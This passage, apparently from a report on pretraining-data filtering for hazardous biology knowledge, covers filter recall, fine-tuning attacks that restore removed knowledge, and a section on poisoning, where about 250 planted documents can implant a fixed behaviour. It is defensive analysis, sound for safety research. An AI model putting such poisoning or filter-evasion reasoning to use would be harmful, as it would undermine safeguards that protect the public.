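Rathi and Radford measured how much a filter's errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but once there were many errors, further ones mattered less. Part of the reason may be that going from missing 1% of the medical text to missing 2% doubles the amount the model trains on, whereas going from 20% to 21% adds only a twentieth. They propose lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the medical text, accepting the loss of some harmless text, and training a larger model to make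 up for it.

Which text a filter misses can matter more than how much it misses. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the data, with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data but raised the model's average error on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much, so leaving in most of the viral data made little difference as long as the right 0.11% was removed. The effect of random label errors is therefore probably a poor guide to the effect of a filter that consistently misses one kind of document, such as scanned theses.

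The fine-tuning experiments also help quantify how much a filter's misses matter, because an attacker who trains on hazardous text is adding back what the filter removed. In the earlier example of a billion-document corpus with 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with 98% recall would leave 2,000 of them, or about 2 million tokens. That is less than 1% of the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, but 20 times the number Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo ordinary filtering.

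The two experiments' results differ so much partly because they measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical papers, which it can probably learn in part from their style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialised questions, which requires more factual knowledge. Familiarity with the style may still help on those tests, since filtered models' scores often rose after the team fine-tuned them on biology texts containing deliberate errors. Both comparisons may also overstate how much a model learns from the documents a filter misses, because those documents are scattered through a long training run, whereas an attacker concentrates such material at the end.

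In experiments by Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues, filtering became more effective as models got larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse at larger scales, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through the filter. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

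*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents can train a fixed behaviour into a language model, however large the rest of its training corpus is.

This is consistent with the evidence that imperfect filters work, because the model has to learn different things in the two cases. Knowledge of virology consists of thousands of facts and methods, and each missed document supplies only a few of them. A fixed behaviour is a single thing to learn, and every planted document can teach it. The rest of the corpus probably contains nothing that contradicts it, so adding more ordinary text doesn't weaken the behaviour.

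A filter that cuts 100,000 documents to 2,000 therefore does a lot to limit broad knowledge but may not prevent a planted behaviour, since 2,000 is eight times as many as the attacker needs. To leave fewer than 250, it would need a recall above 99.75%, and it would have to detect the planted documents, which needn't mention biology at all. O'Brien and colleagues similarly think that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but seems to work poorly on general tendencies such as writing toxic text.

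Some hazardous knowledge may fall in between. If a reader is missing one crucial step of a procedure, a few documents containing that step could matter as much as planted ones. A benchmark score averaged over hundreds of questions would barely change.

### Testing the model instead of the corpus

All these experiments measure a filter by its effect on a trained model, and a model can do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to its training data. Anthropic's unfiltered model was trained on all the harmful text and still scored only 8.7 points above guessing. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so poorly on medical exams, even without a filter, that the team couldn't use the exams to judge whether filtering had worked.

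GRAM most clearly separates what a model can do from what it was trained on. With its virology module removed, the model behaves much like one that never saw the virology papers, although it was trained on them. A regulator who mainly cares what the model can do might accept that result, but a truthful certificate of its training data would still have to list those papers.
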